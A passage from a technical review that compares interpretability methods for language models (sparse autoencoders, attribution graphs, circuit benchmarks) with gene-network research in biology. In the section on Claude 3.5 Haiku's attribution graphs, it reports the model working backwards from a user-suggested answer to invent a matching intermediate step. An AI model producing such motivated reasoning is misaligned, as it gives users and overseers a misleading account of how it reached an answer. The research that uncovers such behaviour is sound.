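The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and *α* sets the strength of that penalty. In the simplest version, *R* is the sum of the numbers in **z**. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers. After training, researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and try to identify what they have in common.

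The penalty is needed to keep the list short, but it can also produce features that the model doesn't have. In the two-dimensional example, let *α* be 0.1 and suppose A and B are both active. An autoencoder with the three true directions can rebuild the activations exactly with **z** = (1, 1, 0), at a loss of 0.2. If it adds a fourth feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild them with that feature alone, at a loss of 0.1. Adding a feature for "A and B together" therefore lowers the overall loss if A and B coincide often enough. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), when two features always coincide, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Gene-network methods had a similar problem with genes whose expression always rose and fell together.

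### Features that change from run to run

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two known problems. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so the list of parts depends on how many the researcher allowed. In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The second already implies the first, and activating both would raise the sparsity penalty, so the general feature may stay inactive on "lion" even if it appears to detect every word starting with L.

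Paulo and Belrose then tested whether an autoencoder finds the same features each time it is trained. They trained several on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For every two runs, they paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions were both close enough.

Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller percentage, and two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, so researchers can't discard them as failures.

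This disagreement is more troubling than it would be in biology. Sprengel and Velten's inferred gene networks barely overlapped, but their noisy and incomplete data could explain that. Here the data were exact and every run studied the same model, so the disagreement comes from the method or from the model itself.

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from the method. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the simple penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of such autoencoders on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% agreement, though with fewer features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that dictionary learning, an older family of methods for the same problem, often recovers the same features each time. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training procedure makes runs agree more. It also attributes the gains of an earlier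 remedy to starting all the runs from the same weights, so those gains don't show that independent runs would agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features returned either almost every time or almost never. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

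The unstable features had different individual directions in each run, but together they covered much the same region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues concluded that the region is real and that each run divides it up differently.

A circuit-level explanation could still partly work if researchers treated the stable features as parts and each unstable region as a single block. But GPT-2 is a small model and these autoencoders had only about 16,000 features. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that agreement is highest with small models and small autoencoders, so the 75% figure may not hold for a large model.

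### Taking the weights apart instead

Parameter decomposition tries to divide up a network's weights because they carry out the computation, whereas activations are its results. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method practical for slightly larger toy models than before, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

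They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

**W** ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction **v** in the incoming activations and adds a multiple of one direction **u** to the output. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them for each token. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should not change the output. During training, a search procedure repeatedly looks for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

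The requirement about combinations is meant to stop the method from splitting one useful piece into many narrow ones. Suppose it split a piece into ten and counted only one of them as necessary at a time. Leaving the other nine in place should then make no difference, but they would all act at once and distort the output, so the split version would fail. In practice, giving the method eight times as many available pieces hardly changed the number it used. The comparison was with transcoders, relatives of the autoencoder that imitate an MLP layer. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match in a larger one.

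The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Many had recognisable roles. One piece in an attention layer responded to forms of "to be" and interacted with another that responded to words that often come before those forms, such as "there" and "it". These pieces were spread over several attention heads, so the heads that engineers built into the model were not its natural units here.

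In another test, the researchers changed what a single piece wrote to the output, and the model began to complete emoticons with surprised faces. They had picked an easy case, and ordinary retraining on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition was far from exact. With only the pieces judged necessary left, the model predicted text about as well as it had after a tenth of its original training. A longer search could still find pieces judged unnecessary whose removal ruined the output.

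It also did not settle which parts are the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with different random starting values and scored how closely each piece's directions resembled their best match in another run, with 1 meaning identical. The average was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, scored 0.81. Those trained to match the model's final output, as the weight pieces were, scored only 0.44, so some of the ambiguity seems to come from what the method is trained to reproduce. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. There may be a range of decompositions equally faithful to the model.

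### Grouping by shared response

Biologists often group genes whose expression rises and falls together across many conditions, without first working out which genes regulate which. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers, 16 attention heads and no MLP layers.

The researchers made small random changes to the weights of each head, favouring changes that did little overall harm. For each token in a passage, they measured whether the changes that hurt the model's predictions in general also made that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token, and if the token became more likely, the head probably makes it harder to predict. This gave each token a profile of 16 numbers, one per head, much as a cell has a profile of gene expression. They then mapped the tokens,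 placing those with similar profiles close together.

By the end of training, the map had distinct bands for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numerals and brackets. Another group contained tokens that a model can predict because a sequence is repeating, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". This group separated from the others while the heads known to handle repetition were forming, which is a useful check on the method. The map also revealed a group that nobody had been looking for, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. These were arranged roughly by how many spaces came before, which suggests that the model counts them. Wang and colleagues could not yet explain how it does so.

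Four models trained from different starting points produced very similar maps, even though different heads did the same job in each. Coarse groups therefore seem more repeatable than individual features, at least in a model this small. But the groups account for little of the variation, about 95% of which lay along one line, from tokens the heads generally favour to tokens they generally oppose.

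Relying on shared response risks the same fan-out error as in the DREAM contests, since two heads could respond together even if neither affects the other. The method can suggest where to look for a circuit, but researchers still have to trace the connections.

### Training a network to be readable

All these methods start with a trained network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the training to make the network easier to take apart. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

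They then took 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything outside the circuit held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

In one task, the network had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active for either kind of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

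A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The test is impressive because the researchers had not built their explanation to fit this failure. The dense models' errors also hint that they may use a similar mechanism.

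Sparse training reduces the sharing of parts but does not eliminate it. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the passages where the removal mattered, and tested the description on new text. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably.

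| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparsity made a large difference, but most weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that passing the test is only a first step, because someone can describe when a weight matters without knowing what it does.

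Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes keeping them interpretable beyond that size as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses sparse models with 416 million weights, trained to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. In the sparsest of them, 90% of the weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights.

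Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, but suggest using them to interpret existing dense models. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

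Biologists can penalize connections in simulated evolution, as Clune and colleagues did, but they can't evolve human cells again under a limit on how many genes each transcription factor may regulate. Even if they could, doctors would still have to treat the cells that patients already have. An AI developer can use the more readable network if it performs well enough. The claim that nobody shaped these networks for a reader is true of ordinary training, but developers can train for readability if they accept the trade-offs.

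## How far circuit explanations of language models reach

Most language models are dense, so researchers usually have to explain models that were trained in the ordinary way. They have come closest to a complete explanation with a very small transformer that does one kind of sum.

### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained the network on 30% of them. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

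The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores *a* as the sine and cosine of *wa*, does the same for *b*, and combines them using a standard trigonometric rule:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It does the same for the sine of the sum. For each possible answer *c*, it then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct and smaller otherwise.

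A single value of *k* barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. When *k* is 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circuit had been forming gradually, and that the sudden jump came as training removed the memorised answers. Their explanation covers everything the network does, and few gene circuits have one this complete.

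Other networks trained on similar tasks need their own explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings produce different addition circuits, and looks for one abstract algorithm behind them. Modular multiplication seemed messier, because networks appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical description, and that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore look incomprehensible just because nobody has yet described it in suitable terms.

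### Picking the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model trained on ordinary text, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output, patching one path at a time to see which attention heads affected the answer.

The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses this information to make later heads attend less to "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. The circuit also contains heads that make the right answer less likely, possibly to prevent overconfident predictions.

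Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by comparing the two names' logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher. When they held every head outside the circuit at its average activity, the difference was still about 3.10, or 87% of the original.

Harder tests revealed gaps in the explanation. Knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over, much as the worm's second gut gene partly makes up for the loss of the first. When the researchers removed the same randomly chosen heads from the circuit and the full model, the two still behaved alike. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had reproduced the model's normal behaviour about equally well, so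 matching that behaviour is not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

The explanation did predict a failure. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They acknowledged that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

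### How to build an attribution graph

Attention heads do many unrelated jobs, and tracing them by hand is slow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that uses features instead and explains the model's output on one prompt at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of how active features contributed to the model's next token. Lindsey's team used this method for the Dallas example.

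The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers then swap these features in for the MLP layers to get a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the prompts tested. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

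Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement for the prompt under study. They add error terms, which supply whatever the features missed at each layer, and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the features work the way the model does.

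With attention fixed, the researchers can calculate each feature's direct contribution to another by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection:

contribution = activation × weight

A feature with an activation of 2 contributes 0.6 to another feature through a connection of weight 0.3. The sum of all contributions to a feature is its total input, which determines whether it becomes active.

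Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning algorithm keeps those with the most influence on the answer. In one example, stronger pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than error terms, fell from 0.87 to 0.70. People then group related features by hand.

Finally, the researchers intervene on the original model to test the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew over later layers.

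The error terms can be a large part of the explanation. In one example graph, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt through features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related problem with circuits made of features, where removing error terms severely disrupted the model. An explanation that depends on these terms is incomplete, even if every named feature is right.

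### What the graphs revealed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. In one case, they studied how it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", asking whether it chooses a rhyme first or writes most of the line before choosing one. The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

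Another graph led to a prediction about new prompts. The user had given the model a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to invent a suitable intermediate step. If so, changing the suggestion should change the result, and it consistently did. On an easier calculation within the model's ability, the suggestion did not affect the final answer.

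Lindsey and colleagues also recognised one of Alon's motifs, the coherent feed-forward loop. Features for Dallas promote "Austin" both directly and through features for Texas. As with genes, the wiring alone doesn't show that the loop has the same function as the one that delays a bacterium's response.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

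The graphs don't explain the model's attention patterns, because the method copies those patterns directly from the model. Given a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, a graph can show the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it identified that option as right. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made a graph "essentially useless". The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, so explaining why the model answers may require showing that those features are off. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, the graph contained almost nothing but error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused the request.

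### How to score a circuit

The gene-network contests compared predicted links with known ones. Researchers who study language models seldom know the true circuit, so they usually measure faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces what the full model does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(empty)]

where *m* is the model's preference for one answer over another, measured in logits, and "empty" means that every component is ablated. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the empty model's is 1, then *f* is 2/3.

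The score depends on how researchers ablate the components outside the circuit. They can set those components' outputs to zero, replace them with their averages, or patch in values from a different prompt. Suppose a circuit neuron's activation is max(0, *s* + *u* − 5), where *s* is a signal of 3 from inside the circuit and *u* is a constant 4 from outside it. In the full model, the activation is 2. The circuit appears to match the model perfectly if *u* is replaced with its average, which leaves the activation at 2, but appears useless if *u* is set to zero, which reduces the activation to 0.

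In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six such choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same method. Their experiments on published circuits, including the name-picking one, showed that small changes in method often changed the score considerably. A faithfulness of 87% therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

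### A shared benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Its four tasks are picking names, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Researchers can develop a method on public examples, but the benchmark scores it on private ones.

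Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of them. The circuit-model distance is the area between perfect faithfulness and the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio is the area under that curve. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out unhelpful components may produce a stronger preference for the right answer than the full model does.

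Patching each connection separately and measuring the effect is too slow for large models, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. A refined version, which uses integrated gradients, averages several estimates taken between the original prompt and a changed one, or between their activations. The table gives distances for some of these methods. Its last column gives the AUROC, where higher is better, for finding the connections of a known name-picking circuit that Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain.

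| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Llama 3.1, arithmetic | Llama 3.1, hard science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, changed prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
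| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The input-based version of integrated gradients performed best overall. Most of these results are far better than random, unlike many entries in the DREAM contests. But the target is easier, because several different circuits can often reproduce the same answer. The distance also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person is most likely to understand. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections account for only a tenth of the area.

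### Does pooling methods help?

Averaging the teams' predictions worked well in DREAM5, and one team tried something similar in a contest based on MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The team averaged the scores from three forms of attribution patching, and in a larger combination added a method that learns which connections to remove. The table gives the circuit performance ratio, where higher is better.

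| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of three methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Pooling four methods gave the best result each time, though sometimes by very little. Pooling the three similar methods did worse on multiple choice than using the best of them alone. DREAM5 had also found that combining different kinds of methods worked better. The evidence is thin because the team tested only these three combinations of task and model, using the two smallest models.

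Only three teams entered the circuit contest, compared with 29 in DREAM3 and DREAM5. As in the gene-network contests, a method's success in one network did not reliably predict its success in another. A method that scores whole paths from input to output had a distance of 0.02 on the name-picking task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, not much better than random. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its method had some of the lowest distances overall, but its distance on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the simplest form of attribution patching with changed prompts.

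### Testing against a known answer

The private examples in MIB test whether a circuit works on new sentences, not whether the model uses that circuit. That can be checked only in the model with a known circuit, where the methods ranked differently. Patching each connection was the best of the tabulated methods on GPT-2's name-picking task but worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples. The best method overall found the known connections less accurately than plain attribution patching with average values. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right connections, though we can't tell how weak from one small model.

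This check falls well short of DREAM. It covers a single task, and the contest entries have no reported scores on it. Researchers had also already studied the task thoroughly, so they knew what sort of circuit to expect. Sun and Toneva used a wider range of known answers, with six hand-written algorithms, but they tested whether two models work alike, not whether someone could discover how either works.

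An AI agent that reports a published circuit after running experiments might only be remembering it, so rediscovery is no longer a blind test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that describes the name-picking circuit down to particular heads, though it credits the wrong organisation with discovering it. The DREAM organisers hid gene names to prevent this kind of recall. Published circuits are also imperfect answer keys, because the name-picking circuit failed the hardest of its own tests.

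In a stronger contest, organizers would train many networks around secret mechanisms and ask teams to explain them. Researchers can build such networks far more easily than biologists can build cells, so the lack of a large blind test is a gap in the field's methods, not a limit imposed by the networks themselves.

### Scaling to larger models

Researchers can now run circuit-finding methods on much larger models than GPT-2 small. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computed attribution graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two, once the transcoders were ready. To save memory, the calculation covered only the 7,500 most influential features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a version of Gemma 3 that also accepts images.

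Public software has made this easier. *circuit-tracer* computes and displays the graphs and lets researchers change a feature's value to see the effect. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training the transcoders.

Explanation quality is harder to maintain. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, used an average of 88 per token, and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but it used an average of 235 per token and its error was 21.7%. Longer prompts make the graphs even larger.

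A larger model might not need a new explanation. Sun and Toneva cite evidence that Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters pick names in the same way, although the larger ones use more components. But there is much less evidence that explanations of large models are as complete as those of small ones.

### Scaling to more behaviours

For every new behaviour, somebody has to choose prompts, interpret features and test the result. Attribution graphs speed up the search for connections but leave much of this work to people. In the vision-language study, human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph.

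In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs. The method addresses the most serious omission from the earlier graphs but does not remove the error terms.

AI systems could take over the interpretation, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows how difficult this is. Two features responded to text about the colour green, but only one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other concerned the numerical codes that programmers use for green. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change a particular answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, where random ordering would average 0.5. Using the passages that activated each feature most strongly, which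 is how features are usually labelled, Opus scored 0.457, only slightly better than chance. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw what each feature connects to.

Researchers can also cover more behaviours by finding mechanisms that they share. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's mechanism for naming parts of speech with its mechanism for predicting different kinds of token. The two were more alike when the next token was a closing bracket or the end of a sentence than for tokens in general, but not when it was an article or a preposition. Some predictions may therefore reuse a simpler circuit that researchers can explain separately.

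These are useful steps, but nobody has shown that circuit explanations cover most of what a language model does. The best available figure for their coverage is a quarter of the prompts one team tried.

### From one prompt to a general rule

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, much as an experiment on cells in one condition reveals only part of their regulatory network. Researchers can also calculate how strongly any two features are connected regardless of the prompt. But a transcoder has millions of features, and many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried emphasizing pairs that are often active together. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it tends to miss inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it.

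General labels can also be misleading. The researchers collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One graph showed a single "say 'during'" step, but this was a collection of narrower features, each used in only some contexts.

Addition is the clearest success. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates along one path that the sum is near 92 and works out along another that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, so the explanation isn't exact. Still, the researchers could plot each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the connections made sense across that range.

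One test in MIB checks whether a model adds by the method taught in schools, carrying a one to the next column. If it does, replacing the carried one in 17 + 25 with a zero should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases and the smaller Gemma 2 in 35%, each at its best layer and with the benchmark's best general method for locating variables like the carried one. For variables in the science questions, the figures were 84% to 99%. The scores for addition may be lower because these models, like Claude, add by combining several shortcuts.

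Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues misread some features when they looked only at ordinary text. They thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but checking every sum showed that it detects a 6 being added to a 9. For features about refusing a request or planning a sentence, nobody has a complete list of inputs to check.

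## Predicting and monitoring a system without explaining its circuits

People who study cells or language models often have practical questions, such as which gene to turn down to treat a disease or whether a model is about to do something harmful. An accurate prediction would answer these questions even if nobody knew the circuit. The winners of one DREAM3 task predicted how liver cells respond to drugs without modelling a signalling network. Both fields have since moved much of their effort from complete explanations to useful predictions.

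### A cell simulated from known parts

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes and very few transcription factors, using data from more than 900 publications. The simulation has 28 submodels for processes such as metabolism and DNA replication. Each submodel runs separately for one second of simulated time, and then the program updates the molecules they share. This works only if the processes barely affect one another within a second, a property Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

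The model was right 79% of the time about which genes the bacterium needs to survive. An earlier knock-out study had classed 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes as essential, so answering "essential" for every gene would also be right 79% of the time.

The model's mistakes were more useful. Some simulated knock-out strains grew faster or slower than the real ones, and because the model was built from known parts, the researchers could trace the differences to particular enzymes. They calculated how fast those enzymes would have to work for the simulation to match, and laboratory measurements then supported the new values.

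Building such a model takes a great deal of prior knowledge, though. Even for *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, a 2020 model by Macklin and colleagues covered 43% of the well-characterised genes. For human cells, many researchers have turned instead to neural networks that learn from data.

### Neural networks against addition

Researchers train foundation models for cells much as they train language models. They train a large network on mRNA measurements from millions of cells, then train it further on experiments that alter particular genes, to predict the results of new ones. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple rules.

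One test concerned pairs of genes. Earlier experiments had turned up 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes, in K562 leukaemia cells. The networks learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. Their main rival was an additive baseline that never saw a pair:

*ŷ* = *y*_A + *y*_B − *y*₀

Here *y*₀ is the normal expression of a measured gene on a logarithmic scale, and *y*_A and *y*_B are its expression when experimenters turn up only A or only B. Suppose its expression is normally 2.0 and rises to 2.5 with A and 2.8 with B. The baseline predicts 2.5 + 2.8 − 2.0 = 3.3 for both together.

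Every network had a substantially larger error than this sum. The sum predicts well because most genes respond additively. Only 5,035 of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, about 4%, clearly departed from it.

A biologist would want a more elaborate model to predict those departures, since the sum can't. In the invented example, a true value of 3.0 would mean that A and B partly duplicate each other's effect, and 3.6 would mean that they reinforce each other. The networks were no better at finding such cases than a rule that always predicts normal expression. They rarely predicted reinforcement and were usually wrong when they did.

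In another test, the networks had to predict what happens when experimenters turn down a gene that was not turned down in the training data. None was consistently more accurate than predicting the average response to turning down the other genes. A simple linear model trained on the effects of turning down genes in a different cell line did best. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over starting with random numbers.

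### Are the scores to blame?

Defenders of the networks blame the scoring method. Researchers often measure how well the predicted differences from normal cells correlate with the real differences. But many knock-downs share a common effect, perhaps because they stress the cell, so anyone who predicts that effect every time will score well.

Suppose that a typical knock-down raises the expression of a stress gene by 2, lowers that of a growth gene by 2 and leaves a third gene unchanged. One particular knock-down does the same but also raises the third gene by 0.5. The average response has a correlation of 0.99 with this knock-down's actual response, although it omits the one effect specific to this knock-down.

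Workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) describe two remedies. The first, from *Systema*, is to measure changes relative to the average disturbed cell instead of the normal cell, so that a model gets no credit for predicting the average. The second is to use only metrics that clearly separate a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Miller and colleagues (not the Miller who studied circuit faithfulness) proposed it in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* and concluded that the earlier failures came largely from the metrics rather than the models.

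Bad metrics can also make models worse. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that they favour models that have collapsed into giving much the same answer for every gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues saw something similar in three foundation models, whose predictions for most genes did not vary with the experiment.

The objection is right about the average baseline but weaker against the additive one. The sum uses real measurements of A and of B, so it is quite informative, and a model can beat the average without beating the sum. *Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods on ten data sets.

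Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases, so an overall score mixes those with cases where there is still something to learn. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that a trivial linear baseline still beats several neural networks at predicting changes in gene expression on one widely used knock-down dataset.

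### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, held a public contest on the problem in 2025. It measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after knock-downs of 300 genes and withheld some of the results. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 5,000 people registered and over 300 teams submitted final entries, roughly ten times as many teams as entered DREAM5.

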